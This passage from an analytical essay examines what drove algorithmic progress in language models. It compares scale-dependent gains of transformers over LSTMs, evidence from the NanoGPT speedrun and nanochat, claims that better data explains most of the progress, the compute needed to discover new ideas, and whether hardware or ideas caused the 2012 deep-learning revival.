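| LSTM to early transformer, sized by Kaplan and colleagues' rule | 352 | 72% |
| Correcting the balance of model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
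| Scale-invariant changes | 2.6 | 12% |
| All changes | about 3,360 | 100% |

The gains multiply, so the last column compares their logarithms. On that scale, the two scale-dependent advances account for 88% of the total.

Small refinements of the transformer give a combined 1.33-fold gain, and Gundlach and colleagues assume a twofold gain for mixture of experts. The product of these two gains is close to the 2.6. Later experiments suggest that the gain from mixture of experts does grow with compute. Counting it as scale-dependent would raise the 88% to about 96%.

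Many commentators quote higher figures from the November 2025 version of the paper. That version gave a 6,930-fold gain by 2023, and a 21,400-fold gain by 2025 for models that kept up with the growth in compute. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, an essay by one of the paper's authors, puts the gain between 2012 and 2023 at only 155-fold for models held at about 10¹⁸ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues have since revised their estimates, roughly halving the total for 2023.

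The revised total is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues' trend implies. Better data, better tokenizers and many small innovations could have contributed to the difference. The comparison is loose, though, because the 22,000-fold figure covers only the years from 2014, and extending the trend back to 2012 would make the gap several times larger. The figure is also extrapolated from a formula that assumes gains don't depend on scale.

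Byrnes was puzzled that the earlier version accounted for nearly all of the 22,000. The paper leaves out several kinds of advance, including those that made it practical to process long passages of text, and these should account for some of the measured progress. The revised version leaves more of the progress unexplained, and the omitted advances could account for some of that.

### What would remain at a fixed budget

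The share of the gain that would disappear without growing compute is smaller than 88%, because scale-dependent advances can already help at small budgets. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of about 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP. On a logarithmic scale, this is 37% of the gain at 2023 budgets, so the move to larger budgets supplied the other 63%.

Because 10¹⁶ FLOP is tiny even by 2017 standards, the values below cover other budgets. They come from the published fits and show how many times as much compute an LSTM would need to match a modern transformer trained with the given budget. They leave out mixture of experts and assume that both architectures balance model size and data sensibly.

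| Transformer's budget (FLOP) | Gain over the LSTM | Yearly rate if spread over 2012–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 15 | 28% |
| 3 × 10¹⁸ (trend for 2017) | 135 | 56% |
| 10²⁰ | 540 | 77% |
| 1.3 × 10²² (trend for 2023) | 3,600 | 110% |

If notable training runs had stopped growing in 2017 but researchers had still made the same inventions on the same dates, the modern transformer would have been 135 times as compute-efficient as the LSTM by 2023, instead of 3,600 times. On a logarithmic scale, that is about three fifths of the gain.

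However, nearly all of that surviving gain comes from the switch to transformers in 2017. At the same compute budget, the older transformer already has an 87-fold gain over the LSTM, so later refinements would have multiplied the gain by only about 1.55 by 2023. With the actual growth in compute, the gain grew by a factor of about 41 from 2017 to 2023.

Adding a constant twofold gain for mixture of experts changes these two numbers to about 3.1 and 83. By this account, between an eighth and a quarter of the progress after 2017, again on a logarithmic scale, would have occurred with compute held fixed. The calculation could overstate this share because it assumes that a shortage of compute would not have delayed any of the ideas.

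### The choice of reference algorithm

When the gains from algorithmic advances depend on scale, even the rate of progress that actually occurred depends on the baseline used to measure it. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers of the same design, trained with more compute each year. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows 63% a year, but they are always twice as efficient as dense transformers, so their rate of progress against that baseline is 0%.

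(The published fits give a rate against LSTMs of 48% if the LSTM's budget follows the compute trend, and 73% if the transformer's does. The 63% lies between them.)

Both results are correct, because the LSTM's disadvantage relative to the series grows with the compute budget, while the dense transformer's stays constant. Using a third reference, a transformer sized by Kaplan and colleagues' rule, gives a rate that varies from year to year, because the amount of compute wasted by the rule's poor balance between model size and training data changes with the budget.

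A forecaster could therefore be certain that models will keep improving exponentially relative to an LSTM and still have no reason to expect any improvement on current models at the same compute. A measured rate of 63% a year is useful for tracking how much better the field's models are than LSTMs, but it is weak evidence of how many new ideas researchers are producing.

If the compute budget and the design both stay fixed, measured progress is zero whichever reference is used. The choice of reference can still change the measured size of a real improvement. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, for example, the step from the older to the modern transformer saves a factor of about 2.0 measured in the older transformer's compute, and 2.6 measured in LSTM compute.

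### How far the total could be wrong

As in the comparison of LSTMs and transformers, the result depends on which model has the 2023 budget. The fits give a gain of about 365 if the LSTM has 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and about 3,600 if the modern transformer has it. That tenfold difference is more than the whole remaining gap between 3,360 and 22,000. The paper's total is much closer to the larger number. (The match isn't exact in content, since the total includes a factor for mixture of experts and the fits don't.)

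The total is also sensitive to the gap between the two architectures' scaling exponents. Gundlach and colleagues changed that gap by 25% and got totals from 485 to 35,860 when they kept the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP at its measured value, and from 17 to 2.16 million when they did not. The second range is less informative because many of the altered curves no longer match the experimental results. The scale-dependent advances account for most of the gain in every case.

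The 25% is an assumption about how wrong the exponents might be, so the range from 485 to 35,860 isn't a confidence interval. But the range does show that the study can't establish whether its list of advances explains everything Ho and colleagues measured or only a small part.

In the Epoch AI essay, Anson Ho raises a further objection to extrapolating over five orders of magnitude, which is that scale dependence may itself depend on scale. A gap that widens between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁷ FLOP could stop widening at 10¹⁹, and the experiment would not reveal it. The same uncertainty applies to the fixed-budget calculations above, except those near 10¹⁶ FLOP.

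### Progress without larger training runs

If growing compute were behind nearly all measured progress, models should barely improve when compute doesn't grow. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, is a well-documented test of this. Contributors train a language model of about 124 million parameters on the same collection of web text, using eight Nvidia H100 processors, and try to reach a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible.

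The first version, in May 2024, took 45 minutes. By May 2026 a group of students at Yale had cut the time to 81.2 seconds (*modded nanoGPT WR*, 2026), a 33-fold speed-up over the course of 82 records. The starting point was already a transformer and the training runs kept getting shorter, so neither the switch from LSTMs nor growing compute can explain the speed-up.

Faster training doesn't always mean fewer FLOP, though. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) lists the changes behind each of the early records. The first nine improvements made training 5.8 times faster. Three of them were purely engineering: spreading the optimizer's extra work across the processors, upgrading the software framework, and storing intermediate values with fewer bits. These three contributed a combined factor of 1.33, and changes to the architecture, the optimizer and their settings contributed the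 rest.

The dark-energy essay relies on AI models' estimates of the FLOP used by each record. By those estimates, savings other than FLOP amount to a factor of only about 1.1 over the whole competition. This can be lower than the 1.33 from three early records because it is a net figure. A new method can need fewer operations but run them less efficiently, and some of the early engineering only removed overhead that a new optimizer, Muon, had introduced.

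The Yale record shows how such losses arise. The students added a small correction to how the model combines information from different tokens, which let them cut training steps by about 2%. But the correction made every step slower, so the total time fell by only 0.7%. They also tried shorter passages early in training, which reduced the work per step. But the program had to be recompiled each time the length changed, which took more time than the shorter passages saved.

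The annual rate of this progress depends on the starting date. A 33-fold speed-up in two years is nearly sixfold a year. The dark-energy essay counts from a 2019 GPT-2 recipe and spreads a gain of about 30-fold over seven years, which gives 61% a year. The second rate is a better guide to the field as a whole, because contributors could draw on several years of published ideas. But they also found new ones. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* notes that many of the improvements from the second half of 2025 had not been published elsewhere.

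By either count, the speedrun suggests more progress at a fixed scale than Gundlach and colleagues found. For 2019 to 2023, the dark-energy essay puts the gain at 2.85 by the paper's method and at 6.77 by the speedrun's average rate. The essay suggests that the paper may have missed some innovations, but also that contributors have tuned their programs to this one task. The competition's founder, Keller Jordan, has said that some of the tricks probably won't work in larger models. The gains look only slightly smaller in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. This suggests that not all of the speedrun's gains come from tricks that work only in tiny networks, but it is weak evidence about models a thousand times larger.

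### What a fall in cost includes

The cost of training a model to GPT-2's level fell about 600-fold in seven years, or by a factor of 2.5 a year, according to a calculation by Andrej Karpathy (quoted in Willison 2026). OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 processors for a week, at a cost of about $43,000. In January 2026, a model trained with Karpathy's nanochat, a small open program for training chatbots, scored slightly higher than GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests. Its training took three hours on eight H100s and cost about $73.

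In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, Karpathy attributes the 600-fold gain to better hardware, software, algorithms and data together, so algorithms account for only part of it. Byrnes guesses how the total might divide.

| Source of the saving | Byrnes's guess |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better data | 8 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Engineering that makes fuller use of the hardware | 2.5 |

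Byrnes chose the numbers to multiply to 600, so they illustrate one plausible split and are not measurements. The hardware factor is itself uncertain. The dark-energy essay calculates that the price of a unit of peak computing speed fell about elevenfold between 2019 and 2024, which would leave a factor of about 55 for everything else instead of 100.

The same essay tries to isolate the gain from engineering using an earlier replication, Karpathy's 2024 reproduction of the largest version of GPT-2 for $672. Dividing the original cost by 10 for cheaper hardware and by 3 for fewer operations gives $1,400 to $1,700. The remaining factor of a little over 2 would be the gain from using the hardware more fully, which is close to Byrnes's 2.5. However, the essay warns that some of the inputs could be wrong by a factor of four, so the gain from engineering could be negligible or quite large.

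Gains of this sort also have a ceiling. No program can use more than 100% of a chip, as Byrnes points out, and no format can store a number in less than one bit. These gains can make training much cheaper in a particular year, but they can't sustain a long exponential trend.

The speedrun and nanochat therefore provide three increasingly broad measures of progress. The speedrun's FLOP count, with data and hardware fixed, comes closest to measuring algorithmic progress in the narrow sense. Its training time also reflects engineering improvements. The cost of nanochat reflects cheaper chips and better data as well, and would have fallen considerably even without improvements to learning algorithms.

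### Larger models at the same compute

Evidence from commercial models is less controlled but suggests the same conclusion. Epoch AI compares GPT-3, from 2020, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025. They used about the same amount of training compute, but the newer model scores much higher on MMLU, a set of exam-like questions. Epoch AI infers that compute efficiency rose 2- to 5-fold a year, based on the relationship between compute and MMLU scores in other GPT models.

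Both models are transformers, so the transformer's growing advantage over LSTMs at larger scales can't explain the difference. Correcting GPT-3's balance of parameters and data would have reduced the compute it needed by a factor of only about 1.6. But MMLU measures knowledge and reasoning, not loss, and OpenAI could have improved those through better data or later stages of training. The comparison shows that growing compute isn't the whole explanation, but it doesn't show what the full explanation is.

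Comparisons between companies can give absurd rates of progress. By Epoch AI's figures, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Repeated every month for a year, that gain would reduce the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million. The difference may only mean that one company was using compute more effectively than the other at the time. But it does show that a model can match a recent rival with much less compute, which a theory based only on larger training runs would not predict.

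### Better data as the main cause

Better data could explain why models improved when neither compute nor their architecture changed much. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) makes this case most directly. Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has practically the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2, yet performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages. Qwen3 learned from more text, much of it mathematics, code and questions similar to the tasks used to test models. Millidge argues that no realistic amount of extra compute would have given Llama 2 the same abilities with its old data.

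He also points to how much companies spend on training data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply such data, each had revenue of around a billion dollars, which he estimates came mostly from large AI developers. Companies would be unlikely to pay experts to write so many questions and worked answers if data made little difference.

Millidge acknowledges that his argument rests on experience in the field, not detailed evidence. The Qwen3 example also doesn't hold compute fixed, since training on more text takes more compute. As a better test, Millidge proposes training old and new recipes on both old and new data, with the same compute each time.

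Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining Progress Is Mostly Data*, ran a small version of this experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published training recipe and one public text collection. The recipes range from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The collections range from OpenWebText, drawn from pages that Reddit users had linked to, to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb. Patel and Han trained models with combinations of recipe and collection, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

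At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, while the newest recipe reduced it 3.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the combined gain. Because the comparison holds compute fixed, it is one of the most direct measures available of progress without larger training runs.

The combined gain is smaller than the product of the two separate gains. Multiplying 12 by 3.7 gives 44, but Patel and Han report that switching from the oldest recipe and data to the newest gave a gain of 57% a year, or about 15-fold over six years. They describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent, because adding one effect for the recipe and one for the data explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. Measured in compute, though, the two gains seem to overlap considerably, and benchmark noise may account for some of the gap between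 44-fold and 15-fold.

Their 57% a year is close to the 61% from the speedrun and the 58% implied by the earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' estimate at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The agreement is mostly a coincidence, because the three figures cover different advances. The 57% includes better data but starts after the transformer arrived. The 58% includes the transformer but not better data. The 61% includes neither, and it depends on spreading two years of records over seven. If each estimate is accurate for what it covers, total progress at a fixed small scale since 2012 has been faster than any of them.

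The experiment may also understate the gains from better recipes. Patel and Han think many improvements mattered mainly because they made very large training runs possible, by keeping them stable and fitting them into memory. Such improvements make little measurable difference at 10¹⁹ FLOP. Filtering could also become less valuable as models grow, as Mohri and colleagues found when compute was plentiful relative to text. Both points suggest that the ratio of 12 to 3.7 would favour data less in the largest models, although nobody has measured it there.

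Part of the apparent gain from data may come from using data differently. By most accounts, OpenAI trained GPT-2 with many passes over a text collection that was too small for the largest version. The dark-energy essay estimates that later replications needed 3 to 10 times fewer tokens to match GPT-2 on one benchmark, but that better text accounts for a factor of 2 to 4 when the amount of text is held fixed. Its author rejects the claim that most progress in general language modelling comes from data, but finds it more convincing for specialised tests such as difficult mathematics.

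Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same web text and compared losses, so better data could not have contributed to their 3,360-fold gain. Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold gain also rests on loss, measured on Wikipedia and newspaper text, where data written to resemble exam questions would help little. For both estimates, growing compute combined with a few scale-dependent advances remains the stronger explanation. Developers can raise benchmark scores much more by choosing suitable data, so Millidge's explanation is at least as strong for rates based on benchmarks, such as the sixfold a year from combined test scores.

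## Does finding new ideas itself require compute?

Estimates of progress at a fixed compute budget assume that a shortage of compute would not have delayed or prevented any discoveries. Researchers can judge whether this is realistic by adding up the compute that past discoveries used and estimating how small an experiment could have led to them.

### What 36 innovations cost to develop

Barnett catalogued 36 innovations in pretraining, the main stage of a language model's training. Each was used in DeepSeek-V3 or Meta's Llama 3, two leading open models, or in an earlier model that they built on. For each innovation, he estimated the total compute used to train all the models for the paper that introduced it. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips used, where he could.

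The table, compiled from his catalogue, shows how many of the 36 fall under various limits on total compute. The last column leaves out the nine that used a negligible amount.

| Limit on the experiments (FLOP) | Innovations under the limit | Share of all 36 | Share of the other 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 14 | 39% | 19% |
| 10²¹ | 18 | 50% | 33% |
| 10²² | 24 | 67% | 56% |
| 10²³ | 29 | 81% | 74% |

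Barnett estimates that a limit equal to GPT-2's training compute would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. A limit of eight H100 chips would have had about the same effect.

Most of the nine innovations that needed little compute do the same calculations more efficiently. The results are identical, so researchers can check them without training a whole model. But testing them can still take a lot of hardware. Researchers tested one method, which splits a model across many chips, on a system about as fast as 480 H100s, though the test used very little total compute. The estimate for eight H100s is also less certain than the one for total compute, because the hardware used for 13 innovations isn't recorded, including 10 of the 12 that used more than 10²² FLOP.

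The totals could understate the compute that discovery requires, because they leave out failed and unpublished experiments. They could also overstate it, because researchers with less compute might have found ways to use less. A more serious problem is that the catalogue contains only successes. It can't include an idea whose advantage appears only at a scale nobody has tried, so we can't tell from the catalogue how many ideas a lack of compute has hidden.

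The catalogue also counts every innovation equally. Barnett suggests that future work should compare the compute used to develop each innovation with its compute-equivalent gain. The gains discussed in earlier sections allow a rough comparison for five of the innovations.

| Innovation | Compute in the original experiments (FLOP) | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | About 30 to 90 at 2017 budgets |
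| Rotary position encoding | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1.44 |
| RMSNorm | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 1.09 |
| SwiGLU | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 1.17 |
| Corrected balance of model size and data | 1.05 × 10²³ | About 2 to 3 for the largest models of 2021 and 2022 |

The transformer was the most valuable of the five and took the least compute to develop. Five cases are too few to establish a general relationship, but they show that a large gain can come without large experiments.

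Barnett finds that, among innovations that used more than negligible compute, the compute used in experiments grew 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4). This was faster than the price of computing fell, but slower than the roughly fourfold yearly growth of notable training runs, so the experiments shrank relative to the models they were meant to improve.

### Did the largest advances need large experiments?

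Josephson (2025) claims in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the largest algorithmic advances have historically needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. He attributes perhaps 99% of the cumulative efficiency gain to advances that work best at scale. His evidence comes from a study he wrote with Sanderson and others.

In *LLM-e Guess*, another version of that study, Foley, Guo and colleagues (2025) report training a reduced GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters, adding one change at a time. Layer normalization gave a gain of about 2.3 and rotary encoding about 1.5, and they classify both as useful at every scale. Multi-query attention, which they classify as dependent on compute, gave a gain of 0.91, slightly worse than no change.

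These experiments used only one model size, so they can't show that any gain grows with compute. Multi-query attention was also the only compute-dependent method that Foley and colleagues could test properly, and training loss is the wrong measure for it. The method lets parts of the attention mechanism share stored values, which reduces memory traffic when a model generates text. Foley and colleagues cite a 2019 test on a small translation model, where it cut the time to generate a token from 46 microseconds to 3.8, so the benefit was measurable at small scale even if few people needed it yet.

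Mixture of experts has a similar history. Researchers built early practical versions with LSTMs, before transformers made very large models common. According to Foley and colleagues, even the smallest experiments with a later transformer version used about 1,000 times as much computation per token as the LSTM versions, and the benefits were similar.

Josephson is probably right that the most valuable advances gain value with scale, but researchers may not have needed large experiments to develop them. He discusses a related objection from Tom Davidson, whose work introduced the compute-equivalent gain. Davidson argues that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. He also notes that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed, even though fewer training runs worldwide are at the frontier.

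Josephson replies that "small" experiments at leading laboratories are now much bigger, and might use dozens or hundreds of H100s. At 40% of their peak speed, a hundred H100s could repeat all the published transformer experiments in about 17 minutes. The reply supports the claim that laboratories with more compute can search for ideas faster and at more revealing scales. This is easier to defend than the claim that finding new ideas requires experiments this large, for which the transformer is poor evidence.

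### Four costs that the dispute runs together

Much of the disagreement comes from treating four claims as one. An idea may take little compute to conceive, meaning that someone can think of it without a training run. It may take little compute to notice, if a small experiment shows an advantage too large to be explained by chance or tuning. It may take little to validate, if small experiments can establish that the advantage will hold at the intended scale. And it may take little to exploit, if small training runs get most of the benefit.

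Researchers needed little compute to notice the transformer's advantage. Foley and colleagues report that the original base model took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train and did at least as well as a rival translation system that had taken 23 times as much. A bigger version, trained with 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, performed about as well as a rival that had taken 52 times as much. That rival was an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several models, so the factor of 52 partly reflects the compute used to train all of them.

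These experiments were small by current standards but not by those of 2017. Gundlach and colleagues' trend implies about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for a notable training run that year, and the published transformer experiments used about 13 times as much in total. The experiments were enough to validate the design for translation. Showing that it also worked for much larger, general language models took later runs with more compute, and Barnett's estimate leaves these out. The largest gains take a lot of compute to exploit because they appear only in large training runs.

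The corrected rule for balancing model size and data, which increases both at the same rate, was just as easy to conceive, but its advantage was much harder to notice. At around 10¹⁹ FLOP, the old and new rules lead to similar models, so comparing them directly at that scale would have shown almost no difference.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models to find the new rule. Barnett estimates that this took 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, about 2,600 times his estimate for the transformer. Chinchilla's own training run took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP by the usual approximation, so Barnett's total can't include it. That run, which confirmed the rule at full scale, used more than five times as much compute as the experiments used to find it.

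With hindsight, much less compute would have been enough. Pearce and Song later got nearly the same exponent from five tiny models by counting all the parameters. Porian and colleagues also reached excellent agreement with the new rule once they corrected the earlier procedure. But they all knew what result to look for. In 2020, an incorrect parameter count and poorly chosen training settings had produced a convincing trend but the wrong rule. Researchers didn't yet understand small experiments well enough, and large ones helped make up for that.

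### Why small tests can hide a growing gain

In a small test, a badly built first version of a new method can perform worse than a well-tuned old one, even if the new method would perform much better at a larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues' fits for the older transformer and the LSTM show how much this could matter. Suppose the first transformer had been so badly built that it needed eight times as much compute as a good one. This is plausible, because one inherited setting made a small LSTM need about eight times as much compute in their experiments. The table shows how many times as much compute an LSTM would need to match each version of the transformer.

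| Transformer's budget (FLOP) | Gain of a well-built transformer | Gain of the badly built one |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 14 | 0.9 |
| 10¹⁹ | 130 | 8 |
| 10²² | 1,300 | 80 |

The badly built transformer would look slightly worse than the LSTM at 10¹⁶ FLOP, so a researcher could reasonably give up on it, even though its advantage would be obvious at 10²² FLOP. The last row depends on the same long extrapolation as before, and the badly built version may not waste the same fraction of its compute at every scale.

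Forethought's essay suggests that larger experiments may reduce the need for research taste, the ability to judge which unpromising results to pursue. It describes the supply of ideas as a series of pools. Each pool becomes accessible when training runs reach a certain size, and researchers explore it more thoroughly as more of them can afford runs that large. On this view, more compute improves each experiment and also allows more of them.

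Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some new methods do worse than old ones at small scale but better in large runs. Researchers would reject such a method after a small test, even if they had implemented it well. Poor settings can also hide the value of a familiar method for years. Researchers long thought that SGD, a simple optimizer, was inherently worse than Adam for training transformers, but a 2025 study cited by Gundlach and colleagues found only a very small gap with the right settings.

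### Can scaling laws replace large experiments?

Researchers can often detect a gain that grows with compute without a large run, by testing the old and new methods at several small budgets. In the table above, the well-built transformer's gain over the LSTM grows roughly as C^0.33, so it slightly more than doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. Testing at three budgets, each ten times the last, takes only 11% more compute than testing at the largest alone, not counting tuning.

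Scaling laws can also hold over large increases in compute. OpenAI reported that it had predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. But OpenAI already knew its training recipe well. A researcher comparing a new method with an old one has to predict how both will scale, and usually knows much less about how to train the new one.

Extrapolating a gain from small runs to large ones magnifies small errors. If the measured exponent of the gain is off by 0.05, the predicted gain is off by a factor of 1.4 after a thousandfold increase in compute and by a factor of 2 after a millionfold increase. Such an error would hardly matter for a 50-fold gain, but it could make a 1.3-fold gain look like a loss. Extrapolation is therefore most useful for the rare large advances, provided their advantage is visible in the small runs.

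Small experiments are less useful when a procedure has a hidden flaw. Kaplan and colleagues' rule for model size fitted their small runs well, but an error in its exponent makes the recommended model about five times too large when compute increases a thousandfold.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the case for a compute bottleneck on software progress suggestive, but based on shaky evidence. That also seems fair for the discovery of new ideas. Researchers found the transformer through small experiments, and better small experiments could have revealed the right balance of model size and data. But researchers with plenty of compute can find advances even if they understand their small experiments less well, and some methods may do worse at every scale researchers have enough compute to test.

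### The hardware lottery

The kind of hardware available matters as well as the amount. In her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, computer scientist Sara Hooker uses the title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. This advantage can grow, because an idea that runs quickly gets more experiments, and so more tuning and better software, while competing ideas stay underdeveloped.

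The transformer's parallel design suited graphics processors in this way, because they do many calculations at once. An LSTM can process many passages side by side, but it must go through each one in order. The parallel design would not help on a machine that did one calculation at a time.

Later software improved the match between the transformer and graphics processors, which have a small, fast memory and a large, slow one. FlashAttention reorganises the transformer's comparisons between tokens to suit these memories. Foley and colleagues found that it cut training time by about a quarter, from 330 minutes to 250, and left the loss unchanged. They report a compute-equivalent gain of only 0.71 to 0.81, but this seems to be an accounting mistake. They multiplied the share of the chip's capacity in use by the number of training steps instead of by the training time. Multiplying by the training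 time gives almost exactly the same number of operations for both runs, so the gain is about 1.

The transformer can't have succeeded only because it happened to suit the available hardware. Gundlach and colleagues found that it had a large advantage over the LSTM even when they measured compute in FLOP, which doesn't directly count the benefit of running in parallel. Hardware could have contributed indirectly, though, because researchers spent years learning how to train transformers and much less time on LSTMs. The success of xLSTM, a recurrent network redesigned to train in parallel, suggests that LSTMs had potential that few people were exploring.

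A shortage of chips may also influence which ideas researchers look for. Barnett thinks strict limits on compute could shift research towards innovations that need less compute to develop. DeepSeek, which faced US export controls on advanced chips, is a partial example. Josephson puts the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 at 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million on more powerful chips for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. But DeepSeek still had a lot of compute for experiments. Barnett estimates that two of its architectural innovations each took more than 10²³ FLOP to develop, thousands of times as much as the transformer did.

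### Ideas also attract compute

A successful idea can also lead companies to buy more compute. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has written, in a passage that Josephson quotes, that a more efficient method typically causes companies "to spend more, not less, on training models", although they could use it to train the same model for less. He argues that a more intelligent system is so valuable that companies put the whole saving into training a better one.

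An advance with a steeper scaling law may give companies another reason to spend more on compute. In Gundlach and colleagues' fits, a tenfold increase in compute removes about 19% of a transformer's reducible loss but only 14% of an LSTM's. How much more a company would spend for the larger reduction depends on what customers will pay for the resulting improvement, which the loss doesn't measure.

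Other ideas, which Foley and colleagues call "compute-unlocking", make it possible to use more compute. They include ways of dividing a training run among many chips, which often save no operations but allow much larger runs. Without these methods, a company could not use thousands of chips efficiently to train a single model. Nine of Barnett's 36 innovations are compute-unlocking.

Nobody has measured how much of the growth in training compute was caused by successful ideas. Amodei describes how companies typically behave, but he runs one of them, and cheaper chips and popular products would also have encouraged spending. If successful ideas caused much of the growth, an analysis that treats compute as an independent cause credits hardware for training runs that companies paid for only because earlier ideas had worked.

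## Was the revival of 2012 owed to hardware or to ideas?

In 2012 AlexNet won an annual image-recognition competition with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, and within a few years neural networks dominated computer vision. One explanation is that the main methods had existed since the 1980s and hardware finally became powerful enough for them to work well. Another is that large networks could not learn well until researchers found better ways to train them. Both explanations can be partly tested by running old methods on new hardware or applying new methods to an old network.

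### Old methods on a fast chip

The core method is backpropagation, which calculates how much each parameter contributed to an error so that training can correct it. Researchers were using it by the mid-1980s. Jürgen Schmidhuber (2019), in *Deep Learning*, dates many of the revolution's ideas to 1990 and 1991, but those ideas came from his own laboratory in Munich, so he has a stake in the early date.

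*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) makes the broadest argument for computation. Sutton writes that researchers usually work as if the computation available to them were constant. They build their own knowledge of a problem into their systems, which helps for a while, until computation gets cheaper and a more general method overtakes those systems. In chess, a program using massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Go followed a similar pattern 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and in vision, deep networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and other features.

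These examples show a pattern, but Sutton doesn't measure how much of the improvement in any of them came from computation. He also acknowledges that computation was not enough by itself. In speech recognition, he writes, massive computation became available "and a means was found to put it to good use".

Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, ran a more direct test in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010). Many researchers believed at the time that backpropagation alone could not train deep networks, because the error signal shrinks exponentially as it passes back through the layers. Cireşan and colleagues asked whether such networks might just need more training time. They trained plain networks, in which every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next, using ordinary backpropagation, which they call an "ancient algorithm". They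 used MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits.

Their best network had five hidden layers and 12 million parameters, and it misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits. The best earlier systems, all more complicated, had misread 39 and 40. A difference of four or five errors could be chance, but even a tie was remarkable for such a simple method. In 2011, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues reduced the errors to 31 by combining several plain networks (*Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*).

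Training the best single network took 114.5 hours on a graphics card. An ordinary processor, which was 40 times slower, would have taken about six months. Cireşan and colleagues say that processors were at least 20 times slower still when researchers first tried such networks on MNIST, more than a decade earlier. At that speed, the run would have taken about ten years. They conclude that progress in hardware may matter more than progress in algorithms and software, though they expect methods that combine both to prevail.

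Their method wasn't entirely old, however. Before every pass through the data, they rotated, stretched and warped the training images, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. They credit these deformations for the network's ability to recognize new digits despite its many parameters. The warping technique dates from 2003 and imitates uncontrolled movements of the hand muscles. So knowledge of handwriting still went into the system, through the data instead of the network's design.

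### The case for ideas

Ten years after AlexNet, *Deep Learning is Human, Through and Through*, in Communications of the ACM, attributed the breakthrough to "an innovative algorithm", which could describe several innovations.

One idea is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Older networks mostly used S-shaped functions such as tanh. These flatten out for large inputs, so a change in the parameters hardly changes the output and learning slows down. A ReLU doesn't flatten out for positive inputs. Another idea is dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. A third is better initialization, which chooses the starting parameters so that signals neither vanish nor explode as they pass through many layers.

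The case for initialization is the weakest of the three, at least for digit recognition. Cireşan and colleagues drew their starting parameters at random from a fixed, narrow range, and plain backpropagation still trained a network with nine hidden layers.

Programmers also had to make graphics cards usable. Until 2007, as Cireşan and colleagues explain, a programmer had to rewrite any calculation as graphics operations to run it on a card. Researchers ran neural networks this way in 2005, with modest speed-ups. In 2007 Nvidia introduced CUDA, a general programming language for its cards that resembles C, and by 2009 convolutional networks ran about a hundred times faster on graphics cards than on ordinary processors. Faster cards also contributed to this speed-up. LeCun (2019), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, names software tools alongside hardware as a major influence on the field.

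In *A Better Lesson*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton's essay six days after it appeared. Brooks points out that people designed the convolutional network around their knowledge that an object can appear anywhere in an image. He thinks that making the network learn this instead would increase the resources needed for training by many orders of magnitude.

AlexNet's dimensions show why the saving could be large. Each unit in its first layer takes 363 inputs, from a patch of 11 by 11 pixels in three colours. A unit connected to the whole image would take 150,528, about 415 times as many. Cireşan and colleagues could do without convolution partly because each of their digit images had only 784 pixels.

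Brooks also argues that Sutton's favoured methods move human effort elsewhere instead of removing it. People still have to choose the network's structure and training procedure, and label the images. His other objections, such as energy use and the slowing of Moore's law, concern the future of the approach more than the 2012 revival.

Sutton and Brooks disagree less about vision than the titles of their essays suggest. Sutton says that modern vision networks build in convolution and certain invariances. He emphasizes how little human knowledge remains in them, while Brooks emphasizes how much that knowledge saves.

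### What AlexNet's developers reported

In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton describe a network with 60 million parameters, five convolutional layers and three fully connected layers. They trained it for about 90 passes through 1.2 million images, which took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards.

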